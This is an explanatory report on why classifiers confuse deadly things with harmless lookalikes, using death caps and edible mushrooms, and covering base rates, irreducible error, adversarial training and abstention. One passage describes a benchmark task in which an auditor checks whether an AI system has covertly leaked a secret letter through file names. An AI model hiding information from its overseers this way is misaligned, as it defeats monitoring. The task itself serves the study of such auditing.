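# Deadly lookalikes without an attack on the model: why classifiers confuse harmful things with harmless ones, and when they should abstain

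## What a deadly lookalike is

A deadly lookalike is a dangerous class of thing whose members are nearly indistinguishable from those of a harmless class by the features available to a model. One example is the death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, which kills more people than any other mushroom and resembles several edible species. Suppose a forager photographs one from directly above for an identification app. The picture shows a smooth cap, greenish, olive or brown, about ten centimetres across, but not the white gills, the skirt-like ring on the stem, or the white sac (the volva, or cup) around its base. If the app labels it edible, the forager may die, even though the software has no bug in the ordinary sense and nobody has altered the photograph.

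The cup is the most important feature missing from the photo, because it would mark the mushroom as a probable *Amanita*. A side view would show it only some of the time. According to the Beaty Biodiversity Museum's species guide *Amanita phalloides*, the base of the stem often sits deep in the ground, and a picker who breaks it off in the soil can easily miss the cup. The Centre for Plant Biodiversity Research's *Deathcap Mushroom* adds that the cup is occasionally poorly developed and that rough handling can rub off the ring. To identify a mushroom after someone falls ill, Pursuit's *Mushrooms are delicious, but potentially deadly* recommends photographs of the top, the stem, the underside and the underground parts, and the forager's picture shows only one of these.

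### From a photograph to a label

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several named classes, here "edible" and "poisonous". It works from features, which are measured or recorded attributes of the input. For a photograph, the features are numbers. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues calculate in *Dive into Deep Learning* that a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels comes to 120,000 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. Features can also be entries in a table that a person fills in. A mushroom dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes 23 species by entries such as cap shape and cap surface. In both cases the classifier has only these features, so it can't take into account a mushroom's cup that stayed in the soil and was never photographed or recorded.

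Developers train a classifier on labeled examples, adjusting its internal settings until its outputs fit the labels well. Given a new picture of a mushroom, most classifiers return a probability for each class, say 90% edible and 10% poisonous. A separate rule then turns the probabilities into a label, usually by picking the most probable class, which here is "edible". But if the probabilities are accurate, about ten of every hundred mushrooms with this score are poisonous, and the rule labels those edible too.

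A classifier makes a false-safe error when it labels a dangerous thing harmless, and a false alarm when it labels a harmless thing dangerous. In signal detection theory, the study of decisions from ambiguous evidence in psychology and engineering, a false-safe error is called a "missed detection". Moving the threshold for labeling something harmless makes one error less common and the other more common. For example, if an app raises its threshold so that it answers "edible" only above 99% confidence, it will approve fewer death caps but reject more edible mushrooms.

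The app can also abstain, which means declining to give a label or passing the case to a person or a further test. Wolfram's textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a mushroom that a classifier rates 90% likely to be a morel, an edible species. If the threshold is 99%, the classifier gives no label, and the walker takes the mushroom to an expert or leaves it in the ground. For a forager with no expert at hand, "don't know" and "poisonous" both lead to not eating the mushroom. The two answers can lead to different actions when somebody can examine it further, by digging up the base or cutting the mushroom in half.

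### Base rates

How likely the mushroom is to be dangerous depends partly on base rates, which the picture doesn't show. The base rate of a class is its share of the cases that a classifier receives. The straw mushroom, *Volvariella volvacea*, which people grow and eat across much of Asia, looks much like a death cap. Straw mushrooms are rare or absent in British Columbia and the Pacific Northwest, so the Beaty Biodiversity Museum warns that a mushroom there that looks like one is probably a death cap. A mushroom with the same appearance would be much more likely to be a straw mushroom on a farm that grows them.

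Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates the two influences. Write D for the dangerous class, H for the harmless one and x for the features:

P(D | x) / P(H | x) = [P(x | D) / P(x | H)] × [P(D) / P(H)]

The left side is the odds of danger once the features are known. The first bracket on the right compares how often each class produces those features, and the second compares the base rates. In an invented example, 30% of death caps and 20% of straw mushrooms look, from above, like the one in the picture. The first bracket is then 1.5, which is weak evidence. The probability of danger is about 1.5% where death caps make up 1% of the two species combined, and nearly 97% where they make up 95%, so the photograph barely changes the probability in either place.

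A classifier's probabilities therefore reflect the base rates in its training data, which can be wrong for the place where people use it. In Wolfram's example, if the training set held equal numbers of three kinds of mushroom but 70% of those in the forest are morels, the 90% probability of a morel rises to about 97.8%. The same correction can raise the probability of a death cap. Human foragers also carry assumptions from one place to another. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes an outbreak in California in which many of the patients had previously picked similar-looking mushrooms in other countries.

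Base rates also explain why overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. If one mushroom in a thousand is a death cap and the rest are edible, a program that labels every mushroom "edible" is 99.9% accurate but makes a false-safe error on every death cap.

### Three conditions

In this report, a case is a deadly lookalike when the classes overlap in the available features, one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, and nobody has altered the input to fool the model.

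Overlap means that the same features can come from either class. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which may express anger or only concentration. The confusable region is the part of the input space where both harmless and dangerous cases occur and the features do not determine which is which. In the formula above, it is where the first bracket stays close to 1. Even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes in this region if it has to answer, and statisticians call these mistakes irreducible error.

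Some fatal mistakes about death caps come from novelty rather than overlap, where the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. The blog post *Recognising when you don't know* describes a classifier built on records of two mushroom genera, *Agaricus* and *Lepiota*, with an error rate of 2.2%. It labels many death caps edible. Its training data contained no *Amanita*, so it applied correlations between appearance and toxicity to a group where they don't hold. Adding examples of the missing class might well fix this, whereas more photographs from above would not fix overlap, because they would show the same caps.

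Mistaking a death cap for an edible mushroom does far more harm than the reverse. One death cap contains enough poison to kill a healthy adult, and cooking does not destroy it. Symptoms usually begin six hours or more after the meal, so the eater gets no early warning, and Brandecker and colleagues put the death rate at 10 to 20% even with medical care. The California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* counts 50 cases, four deaths and at least four liver transplants in the state between November 2025 and May 2026, from death caps and a related species, the western destroying angel. A false alarm means losing a plate of edible mushrooms. That is a small loss for most people, but one of the Californian patients had eaten the mushrooms because of food insecurity. False alarms do more harm in medicine and computer security, where they mean unnecessary surgery or a customer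 locked out of a bank account. Even there, a lookalike should be called "deadly" only if a false alarm does much less harm than the false-safe error.

The condition about tampering distinguishes lookalikes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify them, without changing their true class. The death cap in the photograph is an ordinary specimen, and nobody has altered the picture.

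### Resemblance depends on the features

Whether two things are alike depends on how they are observed, such as in a photograph, by smell, or under a microscope. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two classes that overlap when plotted on a single feature. Adding a second feature spreads the points over a plane, where a line can separate them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the reverse: removing part of an image can make distinct classes overlap. Similarly, a photograph of a death cap taken from above hides the cup and white gills that help distinguish it from harmless mushrooms.

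The Beaty Biodiversity Museum and the Centre for Plant Biodiversity Research list what separates the death cap from several harmless mushrooms:

| Harmless mushroom | What separates it from a death cap | Visible from above? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straw mushroom | Salmon-pink spores, no ring on the stem (it does have a cup) | Only a greyer or browner cap |
| Field mushrooms (*Agaricus*) | Gills that start pink and turn brown, no cup | No |
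| Gypsy mushroom | Brown spores, wrinkled cap | The wrinkles are |
| Puffball, which resembles a very young death cap | Solid, uniform white flesh when sliced in half | No |

No single feature separates the death cap from every edible mushroom. The cup rules out a field mushroom but not a straw mushroom, which also has one. Spore colour separates the death cap from the straw mushroom, but *Amanita* species in general have white spores, and some of them are edible. Smell helps little because a young death cap has only a mild odour. Taste is misleading, since people who ate death caps by mistake have called the flavour excellent. DNA can settle questions that appearance leaves open. Naturalists once regarded *Amanita virosa* as a close lookalike of the destroying angel that grows in Missouri. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Destroying Angel* notes that DNA testing later showed that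 *virosa* does not occur in the United States.

A claim that a model "cannot" tell two classes apart is incomplete unless it names the features the model uses. Collecting more features is often the best remedy, and *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce otherwise irreducible uncertainty. But it can be slow. A spore print, made by leaving a fresh mushroom on paper until the spores fall, can take up to 24 hours. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also note that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more training data, so some of the uncertainty from overlap is replaced by uncertainty about the model itself.

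### Where the resemblance comes from

Mushrooms, pills, skin lesions and phishing pages all supply deadly lookalikes, and the resemblance has a different origin in each.

Among mushrooms, the resemblance comes largely from common descent. The genus *Amanita* has about 600 species, some edible and some deadly, that inherited a shared body plan. Their resemblance doesn't require mimicry, in which selection favours a likeness because it deceives. Kinship doesn't explain every case, since the edible straw mushroom looks like deadly *Amanita* species but belongs to a different family.

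Pills look alike because their manufacture is standardised. Tablet presses make a small range of shapes and many common fillers are white, so a strong opioid and a mild painkiller can both be small, round white tablets. Manufacturers often stamp a code on one face, but a photograph of the other face doesn't show it.

Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that grows from melanocytes, the cells that give skin its pigment. Common moles grow from the same cells, so an early melanoma can have much the same colour and outline as a harmless mole. A pathologist who examines a sample under a microscope can see features that no photograph of the surface contains.

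A phishing page is a counterfeit login page that collects the passwords people type into it. Its maker copies a brand's logo, wording and layout, so a screenshot of the fake may match the real page almost exactly, though the web address differs. Phishing only partly meets the condition about tampering. The forger usually wants to fool a human visitor, and a classifier that judges by appearance makes the same mistake as the visitor even if the forger never considered the classifier. But some forgers also change details of a page to evade automated filters, and those pages are attacks on the model as well as lookalikes.

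## How lookalikes differ from adversarial attacks

A tiny alteration can turn an input into an adversarial example. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, describe a spam email that might slip past a filter once the sender deletes one unimportant word, such as "just", even though the email is still spam. Lookalikes involve no alteration, and defences against adversarial attacks mostly don't protect against them. Some of these defences can make lookalikes more dangerous.

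### Too sensitive or too insensitive

Write h for the classifier, x for an input with true label y that the classifier gets right, and d for the distance between two inputs. An adversarial example is a second input x′ for which:

- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the change is small
- the true label of x′ is still y
- h(x′) ≠ y, so the prediction is wrong

For images, researchers often measure distance as the largest change to any single brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit ε for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who can inspect the model works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the model's error. The attacker then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error and repeats this, keeping the total change to each pixel within ε.

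For a deadly lookalike, x and x′ are again close together, but their true labels differ and h(x′) = h(x). A classifier that mistakes a death cap for a field mushroom is too insensitive, because it gives the same answer when the correct one has changed, whereas the attacked classifier is too sensitive to changes that don't matter.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew this distinction and showed how insensitive a competent network can be. The researchers built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network preserves all the information in a picture but bases its label on only 1,000 numbers, one for each class. It can also run in reverse, so the researchers combined those numbers from one photograph with the remaining information from another and turned the combination back into a picture.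 The new picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first.

In a simpler test, their network learned to separate points on two nested spheres in 100 dimensions, one with ten times the radius of the other. It reached 100% accuracy, but the researchers could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. They attributed much of this failure to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

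In those experiments, the input contained the evidence but the network did not use it, which better training might correct. With a deadly lookalike, the evidence may be missing from the input, as when a mushroom is photographed from above, and a classifier has to give the same answer for identical inputs. So it makes sense to check whether the input contained the evidence before attributing a missed death cap to the model.

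Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same wrong answer can count as either oversensitivity or insensitivity, depending on the comparison. If a classifier labels a death cap edible, the error is oversensitivity when compared with a similar death cap that it gets right, and insensitivity when compared with an edible mushroom.

### How adversarial training can backfire

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step, a program alters the training images by at most ε to fool the classifier, and the classifier then learns to give the altered images their original labels. This trains the classifier to give a single label to the whole ball of inputs within distance ε of each training example, which is reasonable as long as everything in the ball belongs to the same class.

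Suppose a classifier uses one feature, the colour of a mushroom's cap on a scale from 0 to 1. An edible mushroom sits at 0.40 and a death cap at 0.45. Adversarial training with ε = 0.03 requires the classifier to give the correct label everywhere within 0.03 of each mushroom, so it must answer "edible" from 0.37 to 0.43 and "poisonous" from 0.42 to 0.48. No classifier can do both, because the ranges overlap between 0.42 and 0.43. The same conflict arises for any two differently labelled points less than 2ε apart, which here means 0.06. Yet a classifier that switches its answer at 0.425 labels both mushrooms correctly, so the feature is good enough to tell them apart and the defence causes the conflict.

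A larger ε makes the problem worse. At ε = 0.06, the ball around the edible mushroom reaches 0.46 and includes the death cap, so a classifier that is perfectly robust around the edible mushroom makes a false-safe error by labelling the death cap edible. As *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes, standard adversarial training minimises the average risk over all examples and treats every class alike. When edible mushrooms far outnumber death caps, minimising that average favours the label "edible" where the two conflict.

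*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) produced this failure in experiments by searching for changes within the limit that alter an input's true label but not the model's answer. Models trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to these label-altering changes than undefended models. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) described a trade-off between the two kinds of adversarial example, those that exploit oversensitivity and those that exploit insensitivity. The experiments are old, but the conflict between overlapping balls arises for any classifier.

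Zhang and Sun extend the argument from two points to whole classes. Demanding robustness spreads each example's label over its surroundings, so the classifier learns from a blurred version of the data. They prove that blurring never reduces the irreducible error, which the next section covers. Blurring usually raises it. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, blurring with ε = 0.15 raised the error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On another artificial dataset, where the classes change more sharply, the error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. Training a small network for robustness on the crescents raised its guaranteed accuracy under attack from about 80% to 84% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 91.2% to 89.7%.

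Adversarial training raises the error on unaltered images mainly for classes that resemble each other. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compares ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the classes had similar error rates. Adversarial training raised the error on unaltered pictures of cats and dogs much more than on those of cars and ships.

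Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, traced the effect to resemblance by changing which other classes a classifier was trained on. They trained one classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cat pictures and four kinds of non-animal object. Cats had the lowest accuracy under attack in the first group and the highest in the second. When a model trained on all ten classes misclassified attacked cat pictures, it mostly chose similar classes such as dogs.

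Their remedy gives each class its own ε, with a larger one for a class that is hard to recognise than for its neighbours. This pushes the boundary away from the hard class. Lee and colleagues wanted to even out accuracy, but a developer could use the same method to guard against the more harmful mistake. In the mushroom example, an ε of 0.035 for the death cap and 0.01 for the edible mushroom gives balls from 0.415 to 0.485 and from 0.39 to 0.41, which no longer overlap. More edible mushrooms would be classified as poisonous, and the method still could not separate a death cap and an edible mushroom that both sit at 0.42.

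### Are real classes that close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that in common image datasets they are not. A dataset is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The researchers measured the smallest such distance in four datasets, leaving out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels:

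| Dataset | Usual attack limit ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every row the distance is more than twice ε, so the balls don't overlap. Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the label doesn't change.

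Yang and colleagues attribute robust models' loss of accuracy in practice to training methods that fit the training images much better than new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes a similar view and stresses the amount of training data.

Zhang and Sun reply that some classes overlap regardless of the measured distances, because taking and compressing a photograph loses information. They note that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images failed to get a unanimous label, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because one careless person can prevent unanimity. They also estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

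This ceiling looks too low. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of the test images at ε = 8/255, four times the limit used for the ceiling. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because attacks can miss weaknesses that a proof would have to rule out. But calculating the ceiling requires estimating how images of each class are distributed across thousands of dimensions, which is hard to do. Yang and colleagues have the stronger case on the standard datasets.

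Their result doesn't carry over to deadly lookalikes, for three reasons. The first is that the datasets mostly leave lookalikes out. Yang and colleagues say that some dogs may look like cats, but that standard datasets are "quite clean" and rarely include them. Foragers' photos of mushrooms would not be filtered this way.

Pixel distance between images is also a poor guide to whether classes overlap. Two photographs of the same death cap can be far apart in pixels because the light changed or the camera moved. If the labels in a photo collection were shuffled at random, most differently labelled pictures would still be far apart, but no classifier could predict the labels of new pictures. Separation in a sample shows that a classifier could fit those pictures robustly, but not that they contain enough information to recognise the next death cap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this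 gap, noting that their theorem concerns every input that could occur, whereas their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

Many classifiers use far fewer features than a photograph has pixels. In a table that records only cap shape and colour, a death cap and a straw mushroom can have identical rows. The distance between them is then zero, so no classifier using that table can label both correctly, even without an attacker.

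### Doppelgängers

*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) defines lookalikes by human perception instead of pixel distance, which matches perception badly. Two inputs are doppelgängers if a person in a given situation can't tell them apart. They are adversarial doppelgängers if a classifier nonetheless gives them different labels. In one pair of cat pictures that most people can't tell apart, the network MobileNetV2 labels one a Persian and the other a tabby. Ordinary adversarial examples usually aren't doppelgängers of the original images, because people can see the alteration. For instance, Kamberov altered a picture of a Labrador so that the network labelled it a Weimaraner, but the two versions were easy to tell apart.

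In Kamberov's terms, a classifier is robust if it never gives different labels to doppelgängers, inputs that people can't tell apart. Some classification problems have no robust classifier, because small differences that people can't see can add up to one they can. Suppose people can't tell apart two mushroom caps whose widths differ by 1%. In a row of 71 caps, each 1% wider than the one before, the last is twice as wide as the first. If a classifier labels the first cap "small" and the last "large", Kamberov's proof looks at the last cap labelled "small". The next cap is labelled "large" even though people can't tell the two apart, so the classifier isn't robust.

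Inputs connected by such chains form a single group. In general, if a problem has more labels than groups, every classifier that uses all the labels must give different labels to some doppelgängers. The classes are then ambiguous, and no amount of robust training can produce a robust classifier, because none exists. If there are at least as many groups as labels, robust classifiers exist but may be very rare.

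The error Kamberov describes is nearly the reverse of a deadly lookalike. It consists of giving different labels to things that people can't tell apart, whereas a classifier that misses a death cap gives the same label to things that in fact differ. If a person can't distinguish a death cap from an edible mushroom in a photograph, a classifier that is robust in Kamberov's sense must give both the same label, so it will make either a false-safe error or a false alarm. A classifier with better sensors than the human eye ought to separate them, but Kamberov's definition would count that as a failure of robustness. Human perception is the wrong standard for mushrooms because spores or DNA determine the species.

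The definition allows for better evidence, because what a person can tell apart depends on what they know at the time. The same forager may face far fewer doppelgängers after examining the stem and its base. The theorem about chains is most useful as a warning about continuous features such as size and colour. If the boundary between "safe" and "dangerous" runs through a continuous range, some nearly identical cases will always fall on opposite sides.

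### Natural adversarial examples and distribution shift

Some mistakes on unmodified photographs don't involve lookalikes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unmodified photographs that classifiers get badly wrong. They downloaded large numbers of pictures, discarded those that the network ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and kept 80. The collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, another network of that period, labelled about 2% of them correctly, although ordinary classifiers scored above 90% on the usual images of the same classes.

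People can label the pictures in ImageNet-A without much trouble. ResNet-50 labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin, and labelled a dragonfly a skunk, apparently because of its black and white colouring. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out close lookalikes, reasoning that mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals less about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. A model could therefore do well on ImageNet-A and still be very bad at telling death caps from straw mushrooms.

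ImageNet-A tests one kind of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the cases a model later receives. Its classes appear in the training data, but its pictures are harder or more unusual. A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests a shift in the classes. Its 2,000 images show things that belong to none of the training classes, and the researchers chose them because ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to one of those classes. The same problem of novelty arises when a classifier trained without any *Amanita* species receives a death cap.

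Lookalikes can cause errors without any shift between the training and test data. A classifier trained and tested on photographs from the same forest in the same season would still confuse species that look the same from above. Retraining on plenty of labelled cases from the place of use can help identify the cause of such errors. If the errors shrink, shift or novelty probably caused them. If they persist and cluster around the same pairs of species, overlap is the more likely explanation, though the model may also be too weak to learn a small difference.

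### Counting the errors

Researchers measure robustness to attack by the worst case. An input counts as an error if any permitted change to it would make the classifier wrong:

robust error = P(some x′ within ε of x has h(x′) ≠ y)

An attacker will look for a change that fools the classifier, however unlikely that change would be in nature. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues labelled 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly but only 73.71% under attack. For roughly one image in five, the attack turned a correct label into a wrong one.

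A mushroom doesn't search for the photograph most likely to fool an app. For lookalikes, the relevant figure is how often each kind of error occurs among the cases that people actually submit, weighted by the harm it does:

expected harm = P(false-safe error) × its harm + P(false alarm) × its harm

Robust error and expected harm can rank models differently. A model that resists every small alteration may still miss every death cap photographed from above, and robust error counts a missed death cap the same as a rejected field mushroom. Expected harm, however, can only be estimated well from test cases that match the conditions where the model will be used. ImageNet-A is unsuitable for estimating it on ordinary photographs because the dataset's images were selected for being misclassified, so a score of 2% there doesn't mean that the model fails on 98% of what people photograph.

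Probabilistic robustness requires a classifier to be right on nearly all slightly changed versions of an input, rather than all of them. It suits random disturbances such as camera noise better than a worst-case measure does. But *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that overlap between classes limits this measure too, so lookalikes remain a problem even under the weaker requirement.

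### Where the categories blur

An attack can create a lookalike by accident. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that attacks had caused their network to misclassify. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image. They judged 727 invalid because the original label no longer fitted what the image showed. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear image of another class, and most of the people chose the same label as the network. The benchmark still counted these as errors, though the network's label was arguably correct. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

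The researchers estimate that people would score only about 90% on the full set of attacked images. They based this on three people who worked on the project, and assumed that those three would have correctly labelled every image that the network did. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so small changes to each pixel can change which animal a picture shows more easily than they could in a large photograph. Even so, limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same, and the formal definition of an adversarial example requires that it does.

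Attackers can also exploit natural errors. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that an attacker who is free to choose any input can reuse the kinds of picture a model is known to get wrong, without calculating any alterations. For example, someone selling wild mushrooms through a website that screens photographs could send only views from above. Every photograph would be genuine and unaltered, but the dangerous ones would arrive far more often than they do in nature, so an error rate measured on ordinary submissions would be too low. In phishing, the forger creates the resemblance as well as choosing what to send.

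## How much of the error no model can remove

Where classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. Its error rate, called the irreducible error or Bayes error, depends on the available features and how common each class is, but not on the model's design or the amount of training data.

For a photograph that is 90% likely to show an edible mushroom, the best label is wrong 10% of the time. Averaging this smallest possible error over all the inputs that the classifier receives gives the irreducible error:

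irreducible error = E[1 − max P(k | x)]

Here E means the average over inputs x, and the maximum runs over the classes k. With two classes, the expression in brackets is the probability of the less likely class. If half of an app's photographs leave no doubt about the species and the other half leave a 10% chance that it is the less likely one, the irreducible error is 5%.

With real data, nobody knows the exact probability of each outcome, because each case has only one observed outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented tasks for which these probabilities can be calculated. In one task, an auditor must decide whether an AI system has leaked a secret letter by putting it at a set position in a random-looking file name. Half of the file names contain no leak, but one in 26 of those has the secret letter in that position by chance. The best auditor calls every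 match a leak and is wrong for 1.9% of all files, which is the irreducible error. This error rises to 7.4% if the auditor knows only that the secret is one of about four letters, and to 14.5% if it is one of about eight.

### An example with two features

Suppose an app gives each mushroom's cap a colour score. Harmless mushrooms' scores follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and dangerous ones' scores follow N(1,1), the same curve with mean 1. If the classes are equally common, the best rule is to label a mushroom dangerous when it scores above 0.5, where the curves cross. The error is then Φ(−0.5), or about 31%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

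Now suppose someone digs up each mushroom and measures the base of its stem, and the two classes' averages are 3 standard deviations apart. If this measurement is independent of colour within each class, the squares of the separations add up, as Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*. The combined separation is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and the error falls to Φ(−3.16/2), or about 5.7%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the stem measurement, which would give an error of 6.7% without the colour score.

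More photographs of the cap would help far less. Averaging them reduces random errors such as camera noise, but it cannot change the cap's real colour, and some death caps are the same colour as an edible mushroom. Chowdhury and colleagues derive a formula for repeated measurements, though they did not test it on real data. If 80% of the variation in colour scores within each class comes from real differences between mushrooms and 20% from the camera, then by this formula averaging ten photographs lowers the error from 31% to 29.0%. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 28.8%. Ten independent features, each as informative as the colour score, would cut the error to about 6%. The formula also assumes that the noise differs from one photograph to the next, so ten photographs in the same bad light would help even less.

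Software can't recover evidence that a photograph doesn't contain. Sharpening or enlarging a photograph calculates a new picture from the old one, so if a death cap and an edible mushroom produce the same pixels, they also produce the same enhanced picture. An image generator might add a realistic cup to the stem, but it would do so just as often for the edible mushroom. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that no calculation on the features can lower the irreducible error. Processing may still help a weak model use evidence already in the picture. Adding the place and date of the photograph can lower the irreducible error, because those are new features.

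### Errors that better training can remove

A trained classifier's error is usually higher than the irreducible error. If the app had been trained on only a few mushrooms, it might set its threshold for the colour score at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Its error would then be 31.6% instead of 30.9%, and more training data could remove that difference but could not bring the error below 30.9%. A model can also add error by being too simple. If the app could use only one feature at a time, its error on mushrooms with both measurements would be at least 6.7% instead of 5.7%, however much training data it had.

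*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) varied both causes of error on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. More flexible models came closer to the ideal result, but increasing the overlap between the crescents lowered accuracy no matter what share of cases the classifier answered.

A poor model can add a lot of error. Chowdhury and colleagues predicted diabetes from 253,680 people's answers to a telephone survey. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on people with and without the disease. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached 75.2%, but a neural network reached only 57.9% with the same answers. The network ranked people by risk almost as well, so most of its extra error came from its threshold, the risk score above which it predicted diabetes. A better threshold might have fixed this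 without new survey questions.

Irreducible error comes from what researchers usually call aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance. They call uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into model uncertainty, about whether the chosen type of model suits the problem, and approximation uncertainty, about whether training has found the best model of that type. The app's misplaced threshold is an example of approximation uncertainty.

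The names can mislead, because a death cap's species isn't a matter of chance. The uncertainty is aleatoric only if the photograph is all the model has to go on. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the two words for several different quantities and should give them up. They also show that a popular formula for splitting a model's uncertainty into the two parts can be very inaccurate when the model has seen little data. If an app reports that its uncertainty comes from the photograph, the actual cause may therefore be a lack of training examples.

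### Estimating the limit

One way to estimate the probabilities for real pictures is to ask many people. To build the CIFAR-10H dataset, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per picture. If 40 of 50 people label a picture "cat" and 10 label it "dog", its soft label is 80% cat and 20% dog.

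In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the irreducible error for two classes by averaging each picture's smaller class probability. For the cat, that probability is 20%. The method needs neither a model nor the pictures, which is useful when medical images are private. With 10,000 accurate soft labels, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of falling within 0.7 percentage points of the true value. The researchers divided small grey pictures of clothing into two groups and estimated an irreducible error of 3.5%. An ordinary network had an error of 3.9% against labels from the same annotators, so it had little room to improve.

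The estimate comes out too low when each case has only a few labels. If a mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous and three people vote independently, the smaller share of the vote averages 25% instead of 50%. With one voter, it is always zero. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the shortfall is largest for cases near 50%, the ones in the confusable region. With about 50 labels per picture, the paper puts the shortfall below 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

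A more serious weakness is that votes measure what people can see, and a model may detect more. Ishida and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than their estimated limit, which would be impossible if the limit were correct. They suspected that the network had overfitted to the test pictures, but it also beat the limit on a fresh set. They attribute this to a difference in labelling: the original labels came from searches for full-sized pictures, whereas the people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw only 32 by 32 pixel versions. But the network also received the small versions, so these must have contained evidence that people missed.

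Votes can also make the limit look too low. If fifty foragers all label a photograph of a death cap "edible", the estimated error for that photograph is zero. Underestimating the limit is the more dangerous failure for deadly lookalikes, because a photograph that everyone mislabels in the same way appears unambiguous. Experts who have handled the mushroom can cause the same problem, since they may agree on the species even when the app's photograph doesn't show enough to identify it.

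*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that much of the disagreement among annotators about whether a text was ironic or offensive came from labelling noise rather than the evidence. For recognising emotions in text, at least about 33% of the error was irreducible. The study supports only this minimum because estimates of the limit varied so much with the method.

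Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that needs one true label for each case, which for a mushroom could come from its DNA. Their method, isotonic calibration, sorts the cases by the share of people who voted "poisonous". It then finds the probabilities that best fit the true labels without decreasing as that share rises. If a third of the mushrooms with no votes for "poisonous" turn out to be death caps, every mushroom in that group gets a probability of about a third instead of zero. The estimate of the lowest possible error approaches the true value as cases accumulate, provided that the votes put the cases in the right order.

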